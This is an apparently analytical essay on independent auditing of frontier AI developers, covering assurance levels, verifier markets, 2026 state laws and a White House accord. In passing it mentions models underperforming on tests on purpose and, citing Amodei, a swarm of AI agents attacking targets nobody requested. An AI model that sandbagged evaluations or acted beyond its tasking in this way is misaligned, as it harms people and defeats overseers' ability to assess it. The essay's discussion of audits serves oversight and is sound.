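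The auditor they have in mind checks a developer's claims and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- behaviour that the developer did not intend;
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data;
- harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

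Brundage and colleagues leave out broader changes to society, such as economic upheaval and the loss of human skills. They also leave out companies that only use other people's models. An employer that buys a tool for sorting job applications, the kind of case that worried AI Now, would need a different audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer might offer its best-behaved chatbot for audit while its own engineers use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. It might pass an audit and then relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool the following week. It might also protect its public product well but leave its model weights open to theft. Brundage and colleagues call such misjudgments "abstraction errors". To avoid them, auditors have to examine the developer's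 computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, as well as its models.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that the conclusions be withdrawn or downgraded when those assumptions fail. Auditors might review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, return after each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

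### Four levels of assurance

An audit this thorough is expensive, and parts of it are not yet possible. So Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on a given audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through an API, with the option of turning off some safeguards; selected documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
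| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full white-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
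| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. At level 1, an auditor spends three weeks trying to get one model to do it, with the safeguards off, and reports no sign that it can. The auditor has mostly taken the company's word for everything else, including whether it has a stronger model.

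At level 2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether its staff reported only the flattering results. The auditor reads the records of the decision to release the model, asks staff in different departments how they really reached that decision, and looks for signs that the model performs worse in tests than it could. A statistical signature helps confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer submitted for testing. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

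A level 3 auditor drops most of that assumption and looks for models the developer hasn't mentioned. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the auditor records how the company uses its chips and asks about any unexplained use. Level 4 is for a company that might tamper with those records. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, destructively test samples of hardware, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues imagine governments might need this to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

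Level 1 audits already exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage among the first. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with a lot of money, and they were very uncertain about both forecasts. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

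The estimated costs support the case for audits. The estimates are very rough, but even if they were several times too low, a frontier developer could pay for the most demanding audit without much trouble. The auditor needs enough money to do the audit, but doesn't need to be as rich as the developer.

The audits this money buys today are less reassuring. Audits at levels 1 and 2 roughly assume that the company is telling the truth. They can catch a careless company, and carelessness may well be the more common problem, but critics worry about companies that use their superior resources to mislead an auditor. Auditors seriously try to prevent this only at level 3, which Brundage and colleagues described as at least very difficult when they wrote.

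### Paying auditors and protecting them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power for their tests and help from the developer's technical staff. They accept that developers will pay for many audits at first, on standard terms and regardless of the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still want the next contract, so they call for progress on other ways to fund audits by the end of 2026. At level 3, they would forbid developers from paying auditors.

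They rely on AEF-1 for rules on independence. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman thinks these conditions leave large loopholes. The check on an evaluator's employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and nothing in the conditions stops a developer from using future access to pressure an evaluator. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, asks that evaluators who work inside developers keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with those developers. That would address some conflicts of interest, but an evaluator could still be hoping for a job at the developer.

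Auditors also need protection from the companies they criticise. A developer whose share price falls after a bad report could sue, and the auditor would probably have far less money for lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors and researchers who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would also stop developers from suspending auditors' and researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to the researchers at the Ad Observatory. Developers could promise most of these protections without a new law.

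If the law protected both the developer and the auditor, nobody would be held responsible for harm that an audit should have prevented. Brundage and colleagues are especially wary of giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.

Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already may. This is their cheapest proposal, since a poor auditor can do it as easily as a rich one, and it may be the most useful against a rich and uncooperative company. It partly resembles AI Now's demand that companies prove their products safe, because missing evidence hurts the company instead of the public. But the company is only hurt if somebody acts on the auditor's report, and Brundage and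 colleagues look to insurers, investors and government buyers to reward good audits. They concede that markets alone won't reach every developer, since some hardly sell anything, and they discuss making audits compulsory above some threshold.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors from cutting corners to win clients. But they acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require only that companies have some kind of safety policy. Auditors could therefore end up thoroughly checking whether companies keep promises that require little of them.

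### One measure among several

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) reply directly to AI Now in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. They study European law and focus mainly on auditors whom the company does not pay. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent to the Digital Services Act's access for vetted researchers, and it lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products. Hartmann and colleagues want both laws to give access to researchers, campaign groups and journalists.

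They cite AI Now's complaint that third-party audits shift responsibility to researchers and affected communities, and they accept that nobody can rely on these groups to have the resources they need. They reply that such audits are "one measure that can work alongside other measures", including audits by regulators, internal audits and transparency. They add that these groups need adequate funding and that doing without them would be worse.

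Hartmann and colleagues give some good examples of under-resourced auditors who found what richer ones missed. Several audits of Wirecard, a German payments company, failed to reveal that its business was a fraud, and investigative journalists exposed it. NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different races. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, showed why this mattered, using only commercial products available to any customer. Several of the products then got better at recognising black women. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a company can learn to satisfy a fixed audit procedure, while outsiders are free to ask questions the procedure omits.

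These examples are successes, though, and they can't be compared with audits that never happened for lack of money, because those left no record. They also mostly concern faults that anyone can find by looking at enough of a system's outputs. Bloomberg's reporters tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for bias by generating 5,100 pictures and studying them, but they could not have learned from any number of pictures whether the developer was guarding its weights properly.

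Hartmann and colleagues suggest funding this work with public money or a fund that companies pay into and the government manages. Public authorities or a board with varied membership would choose who receives the money. This would help outsiders who now depend on grants and keep companies from choosing their own auditors.

In their reply they concede a good deal, because someone who wants audits as one measure among several can agree with AI Now's objection to audits as the *primary* means of dealing with harm from AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether the other measures exist. Hartmann and colleagues themselves think internal audits are insufficient, because companies can use them to make their products look safe. Regulators are often short of staff. The American bill for an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022 would have given the FTC 75 more people, as Raji and colleagues note,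 because it couldn't do the work with the people it had. If a legislature passes an audit requirement and nothing else, audits are the main measure, even if their supporters meant them to be one of several.

### What auditors think about professionalising

The plans so far come mostly from researchers. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing, evaluating models, writing standards or training auditors. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The interviews show where people who know the work disagree, though 15 are too few to show what the whole field thinks.

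The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor's job is to check claims about the performance and risks of AI systems, and about the organisations behind them. They agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience with managing risk, but disagreed on how much of each they need and how to apply it. Many welcomed standards as a way to make the work clearer and more consistent, but some said that in practice standards often limit what an auditor looks at and finds.

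They were more cautious about accreditation than Raji or Brundage. They generally supported it but disagreed about who should grant it, and some doubted that it would make auditors' practices consistent enough to improve the results. Groves and colleagues conclude that accreditation is "not a silver bullet" and recommend certificates in separate specialisms, since someone who can audit a bank's lending software may know little about social media.

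The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to do the most to build the profession. In July 2025, regulation looked unlikely to help much, because the American and British governments were both trying to reduce it. So Groves and colleagues advise the industry to explain how audits serve clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This is sensible advice for a small industry that needs customers, but it is also close to what AI Now feared, because an auditor who sells audits as good for business will find it awkward to deliver one that hurts the client's business.

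In September 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned about badly built assessment systems, citing New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. Bogen (2025) said in a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, that clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and funding for independent oversight would help. Without them, Bogen said, audits risk becoming "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". A better-funded auditor with a badly chosen task would run the same risk.

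### How much of the objection this answers

The reformers' strongest argument is against the claim that auditors will stay poor. Illinois will make large developers hire auditors, and if the estimates by Brundage and colleagues are even roughly right, those developers can afford thorough audits. Critics can still object that the auditors would depend on developers' fees, and other ways of funding them are mostly proposals. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists was calling for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, and the think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to increase the supply of assessors through grants and competitions.

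Money would matter less to the quality of an audit if auditors had a right to see documents, protection from lawsuits and permission to count a refusal against the company. This partly answers the claim that an audit is only as good as the auditor's resources. But auditors can get the first two only from a legislature, or from a developer willing to sign a contract that may embarrass it. Even then, the methods for catching a company that lies are largely untested.

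The claim that weak auditors make weak regulation is harder to answer. A board like the PCAOB could raise the quality of audits, and California's recognition of verifiers is a step towards official supervision. But better auditors would improve regulation only as far as the standards they apply allow, and someone else has to write those standards. The argument that audits are one measure among several works as a reply only where the other measures are in force.

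Nobody cited here adequately answers the objection that audits draw effort away from stronger rules. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements regulation and doesn't replace it, but that describes what they want. Legislators may still decide that a growing audit industry is enough reason to delay stronger rules.

Waiting could be harmful, judging by the history that Brundage and colleagues recount. The United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and created the PCAOB only after Enron. American aviation, by contrast, got its first compulsory certification in 1926 with the support of industry leaders, who thought that people wouldn't trust aeroplanes without it. But the government tightened the rules sharply only after major crashes, including one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

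## The case for licensed private verifiers, and the state laws of 2026

Even a well-trained auditor needs somebody to write the standard and somebody to pay for the audit. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes a "regulatory market" that would supply both. The government would decide what results AI systems must achieve and license private bodies to check whether the systems achieve them. Companies would choose among these bodies and pay for the check. Fathom, an American nonprofit that has promoted the idea in state legislatures, calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

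### How the market would work

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a February 2026 workshop in Paris where Hadfield gave the keynote. Fathom argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that they tend to check whether a company followed a procedure instead of whether the result was safe. It also says that companies that regulate themselves have no consistent reason to put the public first. So in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities.

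Suppose a state requires that chatbots for teenagers not encourage self-harm, but lets several licensed verifiers devise their own tests. Speakers at the workshop complained that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures emerge over conversations that can run to hundreds of turns. A verifier that found a cheap way to simulate such conversations could win clients from one that still used a handful of prompts. If the state had written the short test into its rules, it would have to amend them before verifiers had a reason to do better.

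Fathom lists several benefits that might persuade companies to opt in: an advantage over competitors, legal certainty, some protection when people sue for harm, and insurance cover. A company that expects a certificate to help it avoid a lawsuit will pay well for one. A verifier with paying clients can then hire people at private-sector salaries and raise capital from investors, neither of which a public agency can usually do.

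Under the plan, companies would hire auditors for the legal and commercial benefits, even if no law required it. Auditors would therefore avoid the chronic underfunding that AI Now predicts.

### Whether the money would come

Fathom admits that the market for independent assurance "has not yet materialized at scale". Speakers at its workshop said that demand from companies was too weak, and that venture capitalists hesitated to invest in a market whose ability to grow was unproven. Fathom still describes evaluation as "potentially" an industry worth several hundred billion dollars.

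Frontier developers alone could not support a large auditing industry. There are roughly five frontier labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues price a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so if each lab bought one a year, auditors would earn about $5 million annually. That might sustain a few specialist firms. A much larger industry would need ordinary businesses, such as banks and hospitals, to pay for checks on the AI they use.

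A private market may also be unsuitable when there are so few labs. A verifier with only five possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale government assessment "could be faster and more independent" than a private industry built from nothing.

The plan also assumes that government can state the outcomes it wants in measurable terms, which may be harder than finding the money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If legislators can't define the outcomes, the testers will have to set the standards as well.

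### The race to the laxest verifier

Fathom expects competition to drive "a race to the top on evaluations". But verifiers would compete to give developers what they want, which may be only a certificate. A verifier that offers a narrow test and a quick pass could then take business from one that keeps finding faults, and stricter verifiers would have to relax their standards or close.

Josephine Schwab makes a related argument in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. In Schwab's view, rules against conflicts of interest don't help enough if the developer still chooses the assessor. One of Schwab's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration had gradually delegated certification to Boeing's own employees, who were under commercial pressure. They failed to scrutinise a flawed control system properly, and 346 people died in two crashes.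 The example shows that a regulator can delegate its work and keep too little control over how others do it. It is not a perfect fit, because a licensed verifier would be more independent of the company than its own staff.

Whether verifiers compete to be strict or lenient probably depends on who pays for a wrong verdict. An insurer that has to cover the damage wants a strict verifier, and it can charge more to a company that hires a lenient one. A developer wants the most lenient verifier available if any valid certificate will protect it in court. Strong legal protection would therefore lead more developers to hire verifiers but make them care less about quality.

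Supporters answer that licensing should deter verifiers from passing a bad system to please a client, because a verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients at once. The state also has less to do, since it has to supervise a few verifiers instead of every AI system on sale.

To withdraw a licence, though, the state has to notice that a verifier is lax. For common harms, it could do this fairly cheaply by comparing complaints. If chatbots approved by one verifier attract far more complaints than those approved by its rivals, the state has good reason to investigate. It can't compare verifiers this way for catastrophes, which are rare and may never happen. It would have to examine the verifier's methods and repeat some of its tests, which takes the same expertise that it hoped to avoid buying. Licensing therefore works better for widely used products that fail often enough to leave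 a record than for the rare disasters that legislators fear from frontier models.

### What the states enacted

Supporters of audits often describe four state measures from 2026 as a step towards this market. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to undergo audits. California passed two laws on the same day in September. SB 813 provides for IVOs, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study.

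| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an IVO | Left to the company | Left to the study |
| Who pays | The developer | The company, at market rates | Normally the company | Left to the study |
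| Access guaranteed | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | None, but the auditor must report gaps in access | None |
| Who checks the auditor | No licensing body | A state agency, which can suspend or end an IVO's designation | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Left to the study |
| When duties begin | 1 January 2028 for audits | State must have its rules ready by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Study only |

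Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, but California is the only one that officially supervises auditors. No state has set the outcomes that licensed verifiers are supposed to check.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit without licensed auditors

The Illinois law's audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that crosses the threshold after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

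The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in specialists. But no agency approves auditors beforehand or can disqualify them afterwards, and nothing in the Act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

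The Act gives the auditor a legal right to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, and any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. This is better than relying on the developer to grant access voluntarily. The developer may still require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention testing models, so an auditor who wants to test one might have to argue that the audit requires it.

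Whether it does depends on how one reads the auditor's task, which is to check compliance with the section of the Act that contains the developer's main duties. One duty is to write and follow a safety framework, which the auditor can check mostly by comparing documents with practice. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could reasonably conclude that it must check whether the developer's statements about its models are true, while a cautious one could decide not to.

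Schwab distinguishes four things that an assessor might check:

- whether the developer follows its framework;
- whether its tests of its own models are accurate;
- whether its safeguards hold up against a determined attacker;
- whether the framework is good enough in the first place.

Illinois clearly requires the first, plus an assessment of the company's internal controls. Schwab considers the last the most important and the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists. The Illinois Act does not require an auditor to give an opinion on it.

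The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

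The state has no automatic right to the full report. Officials can ask for access, but the Act lets the developer redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies what it removes. The Act also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. Even so, the attorney general may first have to decide whether to pursue a company based on a report the company has redacted.

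A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company that wanted to skip it, though bad publicity may matter more.

The Act supplements audits with other safeguards. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that they use internally, and they may not punish staff who report dangers. If an auditor misses something, a whistleblower or an incident report may still reveal it. The state recovers its costs from large frontier developers, which must file a disclosure statement every year from January 2027. However, the Act does not let Illinois keep a model off the market because of a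 bad audit.

A developer can also comply with Illinois law by following an equivalent federal regime, if one ever exists and the state designates it. To qualify, the federal regime would have to include independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### California: official verifiers whom nobody has to hire

SB 813 is the closest any state has come to Fathom's proposal, and Fathom was the bill's official source, according to a California Senate floor analysis of January 2026. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropy and takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

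The enacted text on GovBuddy requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can apply to become IVOs and what criteria they must meet. Applicants must set out their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency will consider whether they employ people with enough expertise and are free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

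To help with this, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will advise on standards and procedures, and the agency will report their findings to the legislature. The engineers know the systems well, and rivals may quickly object to a rule that favours one of them. But the companies also share an interest in rules that are easy to satisfy.

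A designated IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence. These reports could help the agency spot a verifier that has grown too close to one client. But the Act does not require an IVO to give the state its findings about any particular AI system.

The Act doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access. The agency must publish criteria for verifiers, but it doesn't have to set the results that AI systems must achieve. The state will therefore judge whether a verifier is competent, while the verifier proposes how to measure safety. This is quite different from a market in which elected governments set the outcomes.

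### How SB 813 changed

The first version of the bill, from February 2025, was bolder. Its title, according to Plural Policy's bill tracker, was "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations", meaning private bodies that would certify AI systems. Certification would create a legal presumption that might protect a developer sued over harm from a certified model, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

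As it stood in January 2026, the bill would have created a new state body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version in which the commission would publish minimum standards for AI systems, covering compliance with California law, and advanced standards to recognise systems that went well beyond it. This version had the public standard-setter that Fathom's model needs.

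The final Act drops the commission and the two sets of standards, and gives the work to an existing agency advised by the working groups. It also gives companies less protection in court. A company that passed an audit under a recognised standard can offer the result as evidence, but it is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state Senate approved the last amendments by 37 votes to none.

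These cuts remove much of a company's reason to pay an IVO. A presumption in court might have been worth millions to a developer, but evidence that a jury can disregard is worth much less. California has therefore made it harder for IVOs to find the customers that the market may need to attract money and talent.

On the other hand, the original version would have made lax verifiers more dangerous, because even a shallow audit might have protected a developer in court. Under California's final Act, an injured person's lawyers can challenge the audit by asking what the verifier tested and who paid for it, which gives companies some reason to choose a thorough verifier. Compared with the original version, the final Act therefore encourages better audits but weakens demand for them, though it is too early to tell how much difference either effect will make.

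### California's register of auditors

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A journalist who studies a chatbot's answers, or an evaluator who tests whether a model can write malware, would probably fall outside the definition.

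To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists any accreditations, names the standards it uses and describes its services in up to 500 words. Registration does not test the auditor's competence, and the state must publish a notice that it is not an endorsement. Anyone who files the paperwork can apparently join the register, and an auditor doesn't need IVO status to work. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates what the two California laws do when it describes them as creating a "state licensing process" for IVOs.

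The rules that come with the register matter more than the register itself. A registered auditor may not audit a company in which it has an interest that would impair its judgement, or check systems it helped to design. It can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Its reports must disclose what it couldn't examine, including gaps in its access. That last rule is a milder form of Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors count a refusal of access against the company. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

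Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final Act bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while working on the audit.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors' employees can do so without fear of legal retaliation from their employer. The agency can investigate, refer cases to the attorney general, and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. The big accounting firms, which are the best-funded auditors, will therefore answer mainly to a board with more expertise in accounting than in AI.

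This supervision also costs money. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final Act lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If fees covered $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. Deloitte could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might decide not to register. The agency could avoid this by charging less and asking the legislature to fund the rest.

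California still does not require audits of frontier developers, so the register has none to supervise. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues study the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which makes developers publish safety frameworks. They conclude that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

### Virginia and New York

Virginia also started with a more ambitious bill. Delegate Cliff Hayes's HB 797, as introduced, would have let verifiers apply to the state's information technology agency for an IVO licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible and what effects it would have.

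The commission has to consider existing standards, methods for judging whether safeguards work, the practices of other states, and the cost of a scheme. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for this under a companion act, less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for their cheapest audit. The commission is free to advise against licensing, but the Transparency Coalition, which has advised legislators on these bills, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

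New York leaves third-party assessment to developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires a large developer to describe in its own framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As Schwab points out, a developer that hires rigorous evaluators and one that hires "cursory tick-box consultants" both satisfy this rule. The law doesn't require either developer to give the results to the state.

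Schwab also points out that New York punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers an incentive to promise little. Illinois has the same rule, and its compulsory audits could strengthen that incentive, since developers would expect an auditor to check every promise. Schwab proposes that New York accredit assessors and require them to judge the framework itself. Developers could choose their own assessors for about 18 months while the state set up the accreditation system.

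### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish. The first is internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, including against unintended hacking. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

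This resembles the way large companies already oversee their accounts, and it covers some of what the state laws leave out. Having an outsider assess whether safety controls work goes further than having one check whether the company followed its own framework. The accord also applies to companies wherever they operate, while the first audits in Illinois won't happen until 2028.

But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as an achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

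The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies that build AI would then also set the standards that outside auditors apply to them, which is the arrangement Fathom wants to end.

In November, Desai complained that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, give it a narrow task and announce a favourable result. The accord has no rule against auditors checking their own work. California's register will forbid this in covered audits, but only from 2029.

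Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the work's quality. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls, but Desai thinks neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai's own firm, Schellman, would gain from a rule that sent developers to accredited auditors, which is a reason to be careful about the proposed remedy. Strict accreditation could shut out small evaluators who know more about frontier models than Schellman does. The complaint is still sound, and Schwab, a policy researcher, makes much the same one about New York.

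## The case for permanent examiners, in government or inside the companies

An auditor who comes once a year sees little of what a company does the rest of the time. Each of the biggest American banks has its own government examiners, who follow it all year, often from desks in its offices. The law lets them see the bank's records and question its staff. Their agency can order the bank to change what it is doing, but the public learns little of what the examiners find.

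People who want AI companies to have permanent examiners, as banks do, have proposed two versions. In one, the examiners work for a public agency. In the other, which companies began to try in autumn 2026, private "embedded evaluators" work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Both partly answer AI Now's objection, because an examiner inside the company doesn't have to spend money working out what the company already knows. But embedded evaluators are there by invitation, and the AI company can withdraw it, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

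### Which tests a government should run

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues make the most systematic argument for public examiners. They studied nine kinds of audit in important industries. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European audit of large online platforms.

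Stein and colleagues rated each industry on conditions that might affect who should audit it, then compared the ratings with how much of the auditing a public body does. The ratings use rough measures, such as the number of news search results for public concern and salary for the rarity of an auditor's skills. Nuclear cybersecurity scores high on the harm a failure could cause, the secrecy of the information and the dominance of a few companies. In that industry, public bodies collect the evidence together with the operators' staff and judge it themselves.

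Public bodies generally do more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where checking a company's claims is expensive, and where the evidence is sensitive. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A public body doesn't need the company's next contract and can get security clearances for its staff, but it can't expand quickly when demand rises. That limit matters less when an agency has only about five frontier developers to examine.

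Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need full or partial access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could audit companies' procedures and security and run black-box tests. For the chatbot that might help someone make a nerve agent, a government team could test the retrained copy, and a private firm could test the version on sale.

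They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The number should rise with the industry's size, risks and concentration. They call this a rough first approximation, partly because a bigger industry doesn't necessarily need more audits.

The study shows what governments have tended to do, which may not be what works best, and it doesn't measure whether public auditors catch more problems than private ones. Governments may have taken charge of nuclear audits because voters were frightened, and Stein and colleagues say that heavy public involvement is not always effective. They also treat the danger from advanced AI as unclear, so the case for public testing is only as strong as the case that frontier models could do great harm. But they argue that an examiner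 whose job doesn't depend on the company has less to lose by criticising it, and that argument doesn't rely on the nine cases.

The American and British governments already examine advanced models, but with less power than bank regulators have. In June, Amodei wrote that President Trump's order on vetting models before release should go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

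In Britain, Anthropic works with the government's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, calls this an "important collaboration" in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. A company can leave a collaboration, which it couldn't do if it were examined the way banks are.

### Amodei's plan

The private version became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make AI more capable at a slower rate. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

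A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. So the first step in Amodei's plan is for each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other companies. His later steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments, would be much harder.

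According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

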